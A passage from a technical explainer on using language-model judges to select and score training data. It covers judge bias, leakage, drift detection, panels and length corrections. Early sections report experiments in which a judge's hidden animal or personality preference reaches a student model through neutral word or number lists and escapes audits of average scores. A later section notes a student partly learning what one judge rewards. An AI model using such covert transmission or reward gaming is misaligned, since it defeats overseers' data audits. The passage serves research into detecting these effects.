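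Kim and Choi combined two students, two ways of making the judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals, for 48 combinations. They dropped two because fewer than half of the student's initial lists followed the format rules. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student's preference moved in the judge's direction at a false-discovery rate of 5%, and one more narrowly missed that threshold.

The effect was small. The relative probability of the two animals' names differed between the two students by about 7% on average over those 18 combinations. When the students wrote full answers, their choices shifted detectably in two of the twelve combinations tested, and neither shift was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Results also varied so much between random seeds that a single pair of runs was almost uninformative.

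#### What the judges' scores had in common

Before any training, Kim and Choi measured how strongly the animal showed in the judges' scores, which is a form of cross-scoring. They made eight versions of each judge, with different wordings of the prompt or different fine-tuning seeds, and had all of them score the same pool. The measure, which they call emission, is

Λ = log( spread of score differences between judges with different animals / spread between judges with the same animal ).

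If Λ is zero, changing the animal alters the scores no more than rewording the prompt or changing the seed does. Λ was positive in 45 of the 46 combinations. On average, changing the animal made the spread about 40% larger for the word lists and 10% larger for the numbers. The same baseline would be useful for comparing ordinary judges that select data. If judges P and Q disagree about the best candidate no more often than two wordings of P's prompt do, there is little reason to look for a difference in what they prefer.

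To find out what emission depends on, Kim and Choi built judges on each model and had them score the pools from both students. For judges made with a system prompt, what the judge had been told and which texts it scored mattered far more than the choice of model. The pair of animals accounted for 46% of the variation in Λ and the student's pool for 30%, while which of the two models the judge was built on accounted for 7% and whether it was the student's own model for 1%.

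Fine-tuned judges were less predictable. The pair of animals accounted for 35% of the variation and the pool for 12%, but 50% depended on the specific combination of judges and pool. This is the same kind of interaction as in the invented table, but much larger. With judges like these, a measurement on one pool is a poor guide to another. On Qwen's number lists, for instance, the Qwen judges fine-tuned to prefer warblers or slugs had a Λ of 0.184, while the Llama judges fine-tuned for the same animals had 0.049.

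These shares measure how visible the preference was in the scores, which was only loosely related to how much of it reached the student. Combinations with high emission were no more likely to change the student than those with low emission.

#### What the regressions left out

A better predictor was whether the judge favoured lists with a particular side effect. Making the student more likely to write these lists also makes it slightly more likely to name a given animal, because the same weights affect both. Kim and Choi define absorption as the correlation between this side effect and the difference in the two judges' scores. Averaged over versions of the judge, absorption's correlation with the eventual change in the student was 0.49 across 35 combinations.

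They then looked for features of the lists that could explain it. For word lists, the judges favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name. For number lists, the judges favoured larger or smaller numbers depending on their animal, but the direction was unrelated to the animal's real size. Few people coding such a pool would have thought to record either feature.

Even with these features measured, much remained unexplained. The regressions used 26 letter frequencies and the 100 commonest letter pairs for the words, and 14 statistics for the numbers. Some examples:

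| Student and judge | Lists | Animals | Absorption | Explained by features | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, prompted | Numbers | Shrew, cuttlefish | +0.415 | +0.012 | +0.403 |
| Llama, prompted | Numbers | Otter, beaver | −0.465 | −0.016 | −0.449 |
| Qwen, prompted | Words | Warbler, slug | +0.333 | +0.166 | +0.167 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | Numbers | Warbler, slug | +0.332 | +0.191 | +0.141 |

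In the two Llama rows, the 14 statistics explain almost nothing. A regression on them could make two judges look alike even if their scores would initially push a student in different directions. But a strong initial push doesn't guarantee a detectable change in the student's preference. Kim and Choi detected none in the first row, which has the highest absorption in the study.

A further experiment tested whether the difference between the judges was really the cause. In two combinations, both judges scored every list during training, and the reward became

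reward = average of the two scores + α × half their difference.

Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary reward, and setting it to 0 gives both students the same reward. Going from 1 to 0 reduced the measured change from 0.073 to −0.034 in one combination and from 0.089 to 0.004 in the other. The students still moved about as far from their starting point and followed the format rules as often. Each condition had only eight pairs of runs (p = 0.023 and 0.031), but the result is consistent with the disagreement having transmitted the preference. That disagreement made up only a few percent of the variance in the reward, so an audit of average scores would probably miss it.

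Replacing the eight reward scores in each group with their ranks made no detectable difference to the effect. Best-of-n selection and preference pairs also depend only on the order of the candidates, so a hidden preference might get into training data that way too, though the study didn't test this. Using the average log-probability per token as the reward, which takes away the advantage of short lists, reduced the effect from 0.089 to 0.033 in the one combination tested but didn't remove it, so length alone doesn't explain the effect.

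#### What a fixed judge would miss

The preference depended heavily on which model the judge was built on. When Kim and Choi gave the same animals to judges built on the other model, or on larger models with 8 billion parameters, the preference still showed in the scores but favoured different lists. The correlation with the pattern from the student's own model was at most 0.12. With judges from the other family, none of the 46 combinations met the study's standard for a change in the student, and the average effect was 0.002, compared with 0.016 for judges built on the student's own model.

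A fixed judge from another model family is useful because it is less likely to share the selecting judge's hidden preferences. But its scores are also unlikely to reflect those preferences, so students trained on two selections with the same fixed-judge score could still learn different things. Comparing the selecting judges' scores across the whole pool can at least reveal that they rank the candidates differently, even if nobody can identify the feature responsible.

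Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges told to love being rude, harsh or persuasive, each paired with a judge told to love being polite, gentle or neutral. The students again wrote only invented words or numbers. After 80 steps, the students' descriptions of their own manner had shifted detectably in six of twelve combinations, towards the judge's preference in four and away from it in two. The choices implied by their answer probabilities moved by at most one percentage point.

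They propose measuring emission and absorption before training to screen judges for unwanted preferences. In the twelve combinations with these traits, the measurements correctly predicted which combinations would show no change and in which direction the other students would first move. They were less useful for predicting final results in the animal experiments. A classifier based on absorption predicted which combinations would show an established effect with 57% accuracy, while predicting that none would was right 61% of the time.

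## Choosing and checking the fixed judge

Using a fixed judge means that every data set is scored in the same way, but the scores still reflect that judge's own preferences. In the invented comparison of judges P and Q, the fixed judge scored P's selection 0.1 points above Q's. Suppose that P rewards length and Q doesn't, so that P's picks are 16% longer than the pool average and Q's match it. If the fixed judge also adds 0.6 points per doubling of length, P's picks get about 0.13 points for length alone. Without those points, Q's selection would be slightly ahead, so cross-scoring would have made P's length bias look like better quality.

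The tests for length, formatting, validity and choice are as necessary for a fixed judge as for the selecting judge, and they work just as well on it. But they only cover preferences that someone thought to test, so it helps to start with a fixed judge that is unlikely to share the selecting judge's preferences.

### Related judges

The fixed judge should come from a different model family than the generator and the selecting judge, because related models tend to favour the same kinds of text. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Preference Leakage* using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers. The three models then judged the students against each other.

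The team's leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges and 40% of the time when Gemini does. Its average win rate is 50%, and 60% is 20% above that average. The leakage score is the mean of this excess for the two students.

With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Judges from different companies may still prefer the same style, and a shared preference would cancel out in this score, so the last figure doesn't show that GPT-4o and Llama are unbiased.

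Further experiments with the GPT-4o and Gemini students varied how closely each judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

| Relation between judge and writer | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer fine-tuned on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

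The older judges may also have been worse at telling the students apart, which would lower the score whatever their preferences.

A selecting judge chooses training answers but doesn't write them. In the experiment closest to this role, GPT-4o and Gemini only labelled preference pairs for DPO, and the leakage score fell to 5.2%. It therefore looks riskier for the fixed judge to share a model family with the generator than with the selecting judge, though this evidence comes from a single pair of judges. Leakage was greater on subjective questions than on mathematics, and the workplace dilemmas are subjective.

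Blind scoring keeps the judge from favouring a source by reputation or copying another judge's verdict, but it can't hide a familiar style. Li and colleagues asked judges to identify their own students' answers, and the judges were right between 30% and 53% of the time, no better than guessing. A small classifier trained for the task identified which of the three students had written an answer with 82.4% accuracy. The answers therefore carry clear traces of their origin, and a judge can apparently respond to those traces without recognising the source.

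Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut leakage between the GPT and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%. A separate test against human labels measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred a related student's answer than wrongly rejected one. But paraphrasing raised that difference slightly, from 17.8 to 18.7, while adjusting the verdicts with a held-out set of examples lowered it to 7.3.

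### Severity and the rubric

Judges can rank answers about equally well but differ widely in how severely they score them. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models from four providers score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1000. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below them, a range of 219 points. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. Subtracting 200 points from every score doesn't change the correlation, so a team that chose its judge by correlation would not have noticed the difference in severity.

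The human scores are only a rough zero point because they came from essay-correction websites that don't list who gave them, but the range between judges doesn't depend on the zero point. On four sets of English essays, each scored by two trained raters, the raters' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages differed by 15% to 33%.

A constant offset in a judge's scores cancels in cross-scoring, but it can change which texts pass a threshold. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays in the collection passed on the human scores but failed on those from Amazon's Nova Lite.

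An offset that varies with quality doesn't cancel. On the ENEM essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth and 216 below for the strongest fifth. Part of this is regression to the mean, since the essays with the highest human scores include many that the humans overrated. To avoid this, Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by one rater's scores and compared the judges with the other rater. The judges still compressed the scale on two of the four sets, but they didn't compress it on the third and stretched it on the fourth. If a fixed judge adds only half a point for each point of real improvement, a selection effect of 0.8 will look like 0.4, and two good data sets will seem closer in quality than they are.

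The fixed judge also needs a clearly stated rubric, because a vague one leaves more room to reward length or polish. Changes in wording can also alter the results. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubric, the judges' severity ranking changed little in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but more in English (0.56). Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones shifted the judges' severity by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores.

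Scoring each essay repeatedly doesn't fix any of these problems. Most of the twelve judges were already consistent with one score per essay, and the rest needed two.

### A new judge version or worse data

Providers replace models, and sometimes change what a familiar model name refers to. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same essays:

| Change of judge | Shift in average score |
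|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

The shifts had no consistent direction, even within the Sonnet series. A team that scored one data set with Sonnet 4.5 and an equally good one with 4.6 would have seen a large, false decline. Pinning the judge, which means requesting a dated version instead of a general name, prevents silent replacements, but the provider can still withdraw the model, as happened to Sonnet 4 halfway through the study. Using a judge with downloaded open weights avoids both problems.

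When scores fall from one batch of data to the next, the data may have become worse or the judge stricter. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, distinguishes the two using anchors, a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. The current judge re-scores the anchors as it scores new material. Because the anchors and their human scores don't change, if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones changes, the judge must have changed.

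Chance also moves the gap a little, and testing it after every new score produces many false alarms. A standard test at the 5% level, repeated this way, raised an alarm on 75% of simulated streams in which nothing had changed. Li instead treats the test as a series of bets that the gap has moved. The stake starts at 1, and each anchor score multiplies it by

1 + λ · (baseline gap − current gap),

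where λ, the size of the bet, depends only on earlier scores. This version bets that the judge has become stricter, and reversing the subtraction bets on leniency. If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, so the probability that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100, however often someone looks. Li's main experiment had five rating scales and two directions, which makes ten bets. An alarm at 100 therefore kept the overall risk of a false one to 10%.

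A second monitor tracks the scores of new material. If only this monitor raises an alarm, the rule attributes the change to the system being monitored. If the anchor monitor also raises an alarm, either first or within a set number of items afterwards, the rule attributes the change to the judge. The wait is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of new material, which may set off the second monitor first.

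To test the rule, Li gave a Gemini judge a stricter prompt partway through simulated streams of 1,200 items. With 200 anchors, one re-scored after every five items, and a wait of 300 items, the rule flagged the judge in 110 of 120 runs. In half of those runs the system had also become worse, but the rule isn't used to assess the system while the judge is suspect. On a second data set, of summaries, the rule was right in all 120 runs.

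The rule can be misleading when there are too few anchors. In a test with an artificial shift and a shorter wait, using 50 anchors re-scored at a quarter of the rate, it wrongly attributed 48 of 60 judge-only changes to the system. The rule detected a real change to a more lenient Gemini version in all 60 runs, but this was an easier test of attribution because Li's second monitor responds only to falling scores, which a more lenient judge was unlikely to produce.

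Training data often arrives in batches, and a simpler check may then be enough. The team re-scores the anchors with each batch and compares the results with the previous scores. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, while the 19-point shift needed about 100 essays. If the anchor scores have changed, the team can re-score the older saved pools with the current version instead of comparing scores across versions.

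### Using human labels to find shared preferences

Li's method subtracts the judge's initial gap, so it can't detect a bias that was there from the start. The same human scores can reveal such a bias if they replace the first judge's scores in the regression for comparing two judges. The difference in length loadings, d₃, is then how much more credit the judge gives for length than people do. Each labelled item needs several candidates, because a single candidate per item can't show how the gap changes with length. With 100 items, four candidates per item, a within-item standard deviation in length of half a doubling and an error of 1.5 points, the standard error of d₃ is about 0.17, which is small enough to detect an excess of 0.6 points per doubling but not one of 0.2.

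Correcting only the average gap helps less. In the essay study, the judges' typical error was 191 points before correction, 167 after subtracting an offset estimated from ten human-scored essays, and 160 when the offset was estimated from a hundred. Most of the error came from disagreement about particular essays, which an offset can't remove.

d₃ won't show a bias that people share with the judge, but a subset of items that can be checked objectively can reveal it. This subset could include questions with known answers, or copies of good justifications with a necessary step removed. For the dilemmas, the fixed judge should score the damaged copies lower than the originals, even when the copies are longer.

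### One judge or several

Using several judges protects against the quirks of any one of them, but their scores first have to be comparable. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems, estimate each judge's leniency along with the abilities of the models it scores. After converting each score to log-odds, they fit

converted score = aⱼ · (θᵢ − bⱼ) + γₖ + error,

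where θᵢ is the ability of model i, bⱼ is the difficulty of problem j, and aⱼ is how sharply that problem separates strong models from weak ones. The offset γₖ is the leniency of judge k relative to the average of the five judges.

The judges' raw scores differed in leniency by up to 8.2 percentage points. Once Patel and colleagues had estimated these offsets, any single judge's scores came within about 0.13, on average, of the five-judge ability estimates, which span roughly 3 across the models. No model moved more than three places in the ranking. One judge may therefore be enough when the offsets are known and the differences between data sets are large.

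These judges had reference answers or detailed marking criteria, so they had less room to disagree than judges of the dilemmas would. The model also has only one offset per judge, so it can't correct for a judge's preference for long answers.

Another approach is to rotate the judges, so that a panel costs no more than a single judge. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models answer and judge the questions in MT-Bench. The Qwen model put itself in a tie for first place, while the other four judges all ranked it last. With five judge calls per question, the team compared ways of using the calls by how often the top model differed from the full panel's choice:

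| Use of the five calls | Different top model |
|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | 33% |
| All five judges on one answer | 27% |
| Judges in rotation, one per answer | 20% |

Rotating judges works because each judge scores an equal share of the answers, so the lenient and severe offsets cancel, and each call scores a new answer. For cross-scoring, it seems best to rotate by item, with one judge scoring all the candidates for an item. If different judges scored them, differences in the judges' severity would affect the comparisons between candidates.

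Success here means matching the full panel, so these results show that rotation reproduces the panel's judgments with less computation, not that those judgments are correct. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the panel's scores doesn't remove a bias that all its members share. For example, if three judges add 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 points each time a text doubles in length, rotating them still adds 0.5 points on average.

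Errors that judges have in common also limit what a large panel can achieve. To check labels for shopping data, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, combined seven model families with three prompts each to make 21 judge configurations. Each configuration decided whether a product's text supported a claim such as "colour: silver". The average correlation between two configurations' errors was 0.36. If n votes have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

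n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes, which for 21 votes is 2.6. Adding more configurations with the same correlation could never raise this above 1 / 0.36, or about 2.8.

Using judges from different model families improved accuracy more than using different prompts. Three families with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts. Agreement among all 21 judges was still informative, since an expert overturned none of the 100 unanimous verdicts they checked but 12 of 300 split verdicts. The answer to this task is usually in the product text, so unanimity would mean less for the dilemmas, where all the judges might share a preference for the same option.

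### Which conclusions to report

A second judge can change what a study is entitled to claim. Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, tested whether image generators benefit from writing a plan before they draw. They replaced the plan with other text and had a judge score the images from 0 to 2. In two systems, one sentence from an unrelated language model seemed to work better than the generator's own plan:

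| System | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| T2I-R1 | +0.13 ± 0.06 | 0.00 ± 0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B with SDXL | +0.11 ± 0.05 | +0.05 ± 0.05 |

The figures after ± are standard errors. The second judge gave images from the generator's own plan about the same scores as the first judge did, but gave images from the outside sentence lower scores. Xu and colleagues therefore withdrew the claim that the sentence was better and reported only that it was at least as good. Their other main results held under both judges, including the finding that meaningless filler of the same length didn't help.

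The two estimates for the second system differ by only 0.06, which could easily be noise, so the second judge's result doesn't prove that the first was biased. The difference between the judges needs its own test.

Agreement between the judges didn't guarantee that their scores matched people's either. In a third system, both judges scored images made from a short, correct description of the subject more than 0.2 points higher than images made from the generator's own plan. On 40 prompts where two people also scored the images, this advantage was 0.38 points in the first judge's scores and 0.03 in the people's, each with a standard error of 0.11. Both judges are Qwen vision-language models, so they may well share preferences, although Xu and colleagues describe them as coming from different families.

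For the dilemmas, a team could score the selections by P and Q with the fixed judge, a second judge from an unrelated family, and people on a subset of items. Invented results might look like this, with standard errors of about 0.05 for the judges and 0.15 for people:

| Comparison | Fixed judge | Second judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| P's selection minus the pool | +0.9 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Q's selection minus the pool | +0.8 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
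| P's selection minus Q's | +0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

Both selections beat the pool under every judge and among people, so the team can report that as a finding about the data. P's selection beats Q's under only one judge. The team should name that judge when publishing this result, present it beside the results that don't support it, and avoid calling P's selection better.

The team should choose the judges and the comparisons before seeing any scores, or it could keep adding judges until one gives the result it wants. It should also define in advance when a result holds across judges. Requiring statistical significance under every judge is too strict, because if each of three judges independently has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, all three will detect it only 51% of the time. A better rule requires that the estimates have the same sign, the combined estimate is clearly different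 from zero, and a direct test finds no substantial disagreement between the judges.

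## Correcting the selection and checking the trained model

If the tests show that the selecting judge overlooks invalid answers, favours option B and rewards length itself, several remedies can keep those biases out of the training data. The safest remedies don't rely on an estimated loading, because any error in the estimate would become a new bias, so they are worth trying first. Every remedy can also damage the data, and the only way to find out how much is to train a student on the result.

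### Discarding invalid candidates

Validity checks should run before the judge scores anything. In the running example, they remove candidate 4, so a threshold of 7 keeps only candidate 2. In Fetanat's study of invalid code, a parser would have removed more than half of one model's answers that the judge approved.

The filter can change the pool in other ways, though. If 30% of the candidates for B hit the token limit and only 5% of those for A do, an evenly divided pool becomes 42% B before the judge scores it. Items with no valid candidates disappear, and they are probably the hardest ones. Comparing the pool before and after the filter reveals both effects, and a higher token limit or more samples for the affected items may fix them.

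Filters that test more than format can pass examples at more uneven rates across languages. Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility*, generated labelled news and sentiment examples in four African languages. In one check, the generator changed an example's topic or sentiment, and the example passed only if a classifier then predicted the new label. In Amharic 33.4% of examples passed, compared with 53% to 59% in Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. A pipeline that enforced this check would have far less Amharic data to choose from, even if the low pass rate was mainly due to the classifier being inaccurate in Amharic.

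### Rewriting the rubric or retraining the judge

Sometimes the judge's instructions are at fault. For the dilemmas, a team could tell the judge to ignore which option the writer chose and to give no credit for repeating a point. This is easy, but a new prompt may change the judge's severity and all its loadings, so the judge has to go through the tests again. A judge told to ignore length may also start giving too little credit for additional reasons.

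Changing the scale also changes how often answers tie for the top score. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three judges score the same 15,406 answers in five formats. When the judges could only accept or reject, 77–78% of prompts had a tie for the top score, so the pipeline chose among the tied answers at random. On a scale from 0 to 100, 40–47% of prompts still had ties. The judges used at most 37 of the 101 possible scores, mostly multiples of five, which gave about as much resolution as 7 to 12 equally used levels. Switching to accept-or-reject scoring may therefore make the selected data lean less towards long answers only because the pipeline picks at random more often.

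If the team controls the judge's weights, it can retrain the judge. For this purpose, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (*Toward robust LLM-based judges*, 2026) first built a benchmark from pairs of answers that people had ranked. For most kinds of bias, they rewrote the worse answer to add an appealing but irrelevant feature, such as extra words or tidy formatting, and removed that feature from the better answer. They then measured the share of a judge's correct verdicts that became wrong. For length, the share was 11.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 30.5% for o4-mini. Two models trained to score answers were almost equally accurate on the original pairs (83.1% and 83.0%), but one lost 23.3% of its correct verdicts across the biases tested and the other lost 11.4%.

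Zhou and colleagues train a judge on pairs in which the rejected answer has one of these features, and report that this reduces the biases and largely preserves the judge's general ability. But if a feature appears mainly in rejected answers, the judge could learn to penalize it everywhere, including length in an answer that needs to be long. In the length part of the benchmark, the worse answer is always the longer one, so a judge that penalizes length would do well on it. The condensing test would be more likely to expose the problem, because such a judge would score the condensed answers much too high.

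### Comparing candidates of the same kind

A pipeline can leave the scores unchanged and restrict which candidates it compares. For each item, it can draw one valid candidate at random, then keep the highest-scoring candidate with the same option. Over many items, the selected set will have about the same share of option B as the pool, however strongly the judge prefers B. For length, the pipeline can split each item's candidates into a shorter and a longer half, pick one half at random, and keep the highest-scoring candidate in it.

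Quotas leave fewer candidates to choose from. If four of an item's eight candidates chose each option, a quota leaves four, and the gain from picking the best falls from 1.42 standard deviations to 1.03. Adding two length bands might leave only two, with a gain of 0.56. More candidates can make up for this, but each has to be generated and judged. Wide length bands exclude fewer candidates, but some preference for length remains within each band.

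A quota on choice also needs a suitable target proportion. Matching the proportions in the candidate pool preserves whatever leaning the generator had. Forcing an even split is worse for items where seven of eight candidates answer A, because the pipeline may have to keep the only candidate for B even if its argument is poor. When questions have correct answers, the quota keeps wrong answers, so it only suits options that the criterion treats as equal.

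The pipeline can draw both answers in a preference pair from the same option and length band. The pairs then give the student no contrast between options A and B, and little between long and short answers.

### Subtracting the length slope

Another remedy is to correct each score before selection:

corrected score = score − s · log₂(words / reference length),

where s is the number of points to remove per doubling. The obvious value for s is the regression's loading of 0.6, but that loading includes whatever makes longer answers better.

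In the running example, the first two candidates both choose to tell the manager. Suppose candidate 1, at 60 words, gives one reason, that the colleague is falsifying the records. Candidate 2, at 140 words, gives the same reason and adds that the manager could arrange family leave and that other staff are covering the missing hours. Candidate 2 is longer because it considers more, and the judge should reward it for considering more. Suppose also that candidate 1 states its reason so well that it scores 7.5 instead of 6, while candidate 2 still scores 8.

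| | Words | Score | Corrected, s = 0.6 | Corrected, s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 60 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Candidate 2 | 140 | 8.0 | 7.3 | 7.9 |

With 60 words as the reference length, correcting for the full slope takes 0.73 points from candidate 2, and the less complete answer wins. If padding and condensing the answers shows that only 0.1 of the 0.6 is credit for length itself, the team should correct for only that part, and candidate 2 keeps its lead.

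How much this matters over a whole data set depends on how closely length and quality are related. Suppose the judge's scores reflect only quality, and their correlation with log length within items is ρ. Subtracting the full slope then multiplies the gain in quality from best-of-n selection by √(1 − ρ²), assuming normal distributions. With the correlation of 0.3 from the earlier example, the loss is about 5%, which a team might accept. At 0.6, the loss is 20%, and the correlations between length and score for the exam questions were at least that high.

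The correction also applies an average slope to every item, including those where the judge did not reward length. Because it raises the scores of very short answers, it can let broken ones through, as happened with doctored answers in Length-Controlled AlpacaEval.

### Penalising length in training

Reinforcement learning has no selected set to correct, so the correction has to go into the reward. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, which shares only its main title with Soumik's study. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model without instruction tuning, on medical questions for 100 steps of GRPO. A judge rated each answer against a rubric written for that question. They varied the judge and tested the students on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading rubrics. Some of their results:

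| Training judge | Characters per answer | Score, answers up to 1,024 tokens | Score, answers up to 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 1,610 | 0.266 | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3,016 | 0.310 | 0.296 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3,869 | 0.296 | 0.339 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4,260 | 0.317 | 0.338 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4,742 | 0.208 | 0.322 |
| GPT-4o-mini with length penalty | 1,815 | 0.314 | – |
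| GPT-4o-mini with LoRA | 1,629 | 0.295 | – |

Every judge in the table made the student's answers much longer, in one case nearly three times as long. A length penalty brought the GPT-4o-mini student's answers almost back to their original length, and the student's score rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, also kept answers short without lowering the score.

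"Without a loss" needs a qualification because the results differ between the two columns of scores. The student trained with gpt-oss-120b did worse than the untrained model under the shorter limit, which cuts off long answers, but clearly better under the higher one. The GPT-4o-mini student without a penalty also rose from 0.296 to 0.339. The columns cover different numbers of prompts (1,000 and 3,931), but the untrained model's score hardly changed between them, so the limit is the likelier cause. The penalty therefore did not lower the score when answers had to be short. It is unknown whether the penalised student would match 0.339 with the higher limit, and some of the extra length may have been useful.

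GPT-4o-mini also graded all these answers, including those of the student it had trained. When GLM-5.3-Flash regraded the longer-limit answers, that student's score fell by about 3 points out of 100, while the DeepSeek student's fell by less than one. This looks like a small case of a student learning what one judge rewards, since such a student should lose more points when another judge grades it.

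Any length penalty can lead the student to drop useful content along with the padding. A penalty that starts only above a set length should do less harm than one that applies to every word. A team can check for lost content by comparing answers with a list of the points each one needs to contain.

### Limiting what the judge may decide

Pipeline designers can also limit an unreliable judge's power to decide which answer is selected. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) tested this in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, using HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that usually require combining facts from two Wikipedia articles. The model wrote four answers to each question, and DeepSeek-R1 7B, a small reasoning model, judged them. Their pipeline returns the most common answer by default. The judge's choice replaces it only if that choice appears word for word in the source documents and the common answer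 doesn't. If neither appears there, the pipeline may use a separately derived answer that does.

After settling the rule on other questions, they ran it once on 30 new ones:

| Who decides | Exact matches out of 30 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First answer generated | 4 | 13.3% |
| Majority vote | 6 | 20.0% |
| Judge, unrestricted | 3 | 10.0% |
| Judge, restricted | 8 | 26.7% |

The unrestricted judge did worse than taking the first answer. But the test had only 30 questions, and the differences were small. The unrestricted judge got three fewer right than majority vote, and the restricted judge got two more than the vote (p = 0.5). Even the five-answer gap between the two judges isn't statistically significant (p = 0.0625). On a set of 300 questions, with answers from four differently trained models, majority vote got 46 right, the unrestricted judge 47 and the restricted judge 52. The small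 test shows that a judge can do worse than no judge on a given batch, but the larger one suggests that this judge mostly didn't help.

The restricted rule also has an advantage over the judge because it can return the separately derived answer, which isn't among the candidates. It did so for four of the 30 questions. On a set of 500 arithmetic problems, the rule scored 58.2% and the judge 56.8%, but the rule didn't use the judge's preference. It returned the derived answer if that passed a check, and otherwise the most common answer. So these results support checking answers against evidence or a calculation more than restricting a judge.

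As Zhang and colleagues point out, word-for-word matching rejects correct paraphrases. It also accepts wrong answers that happen to appear in the documents, and a student model trained on the results might learn to copy phrases. For the dilemmas, the generator's default answer is a bigger problem. If each of seven candidates independently has a 60% chance of choosing B, B wins the majority about 71% of the time, so a majority rule would strengthen the generator's leaning even without the judge's influence.

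A second judge can provide the restriction instead. Liu, Harrington and colleagues had two judges rate every answer during training. When the judges strongly disagreed on an answer, the team replaced its reward with the average for its group, so that the answer had no effect on the update. This raised the student's score only from 33.9 to 34.2 out of 100 when GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward, but from 30.7 to 34.7 when the reward was the average of both judges' ratings (Gemini and DeepSeek). The results were very sensitive to the threshold for disagreement. On the 1,000-prompt subset, the score was 0.301, 0.330 and 0.273 at three neighbouring thresholds, which suggests a lot of variation between runs.

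Judges can also disagree just because one is stricter. In further runs pairing GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating to 99.6% of the excluded answers. The team also warns that the rule discards cases in which only one judge detects a safety problem. Adjusting for each judge's strictness first would at least limit the exclusions to real disagreements.

For the dilemmas, it may be enough to use the judge only to discard the lower-scoring half of each item's candidates, then choose at random from the rest. With eight candidates, this roughly halves both the average gain, from 1.42 standard deviations to 0.73, and the unwanted shift in length, so the selected answers would be about 8% longer than the pool instead of 16%. A team that doubts its judge may prefer this even though the ratio of benefit to bias stays the same.

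### Whether the student picks up the bias

All these remedies take extra work, which would be wasted if bias in the training data didn't affect the student. Gondara and colleagues trained models on one judge's selections to see the effect. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored answers to 4,000 prompts in the five formats. For each format, the team kept the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, then the top 10%, 25% or 50% of those. They used each set to fine-tune Qwen3-4B three times with LoRA. They also trained students on random answers, on the longest answers, and on the whole pool, for 66 models in all. Four other judges compared the students' answers to 300 new prompts against strong reference answers.

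The formats selected very different data. The average overlap between two formats' sets, as a share of all the examples in either set, was 0.02 for the smallest sets and 0.15 for the largest. Two independent random selections of those sizes would overlap by about 0.01 and 0.07, so the formats agreed only a little more than chance. Yet no format's students beat another's under more than one of the four evaluating judges. With the largest sets, students trained on selected data beat those trained on random data by 0.03 to 0.11 in win rate, depending on the format and evaluator.

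That advantage doesn't seem to come from length or formatting. Students trained on selected data wrote answers averaging 1,044 to 1,257 characters, against 1,072 to 1,113 for those trained on random data, and used markdown only slightly more often. Controlling for length and markdown in a regression with a constant for each prompt changed every difference between selected and random data by less than 0.02.

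This is only partly reassuring. All five sets reflect the same judge's preferences, so similar students would be expected if those preferences had reached all of them equally. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 0.03 to 0.05, and Gondara and colleagues describe the differences between formats as undetected rather than absent. LLM judges did all the grading, so a preference they share with DeepSeek could explain some of the advantage over random data.

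The selected data may not have been much longer than the pool, in which case the student had little length bias to learn. Training cut examples off at 1,024 tokens, which truncated 1.8% to 6.2% of each selected set and 4.3% of the whole pool. If DeepSeek had strongly favoured very long answers, the selected sets should have had a consistently higher share of them than the pool. The student did change in CantoneseLLM v2, where the selection rule explicitly favoured length.

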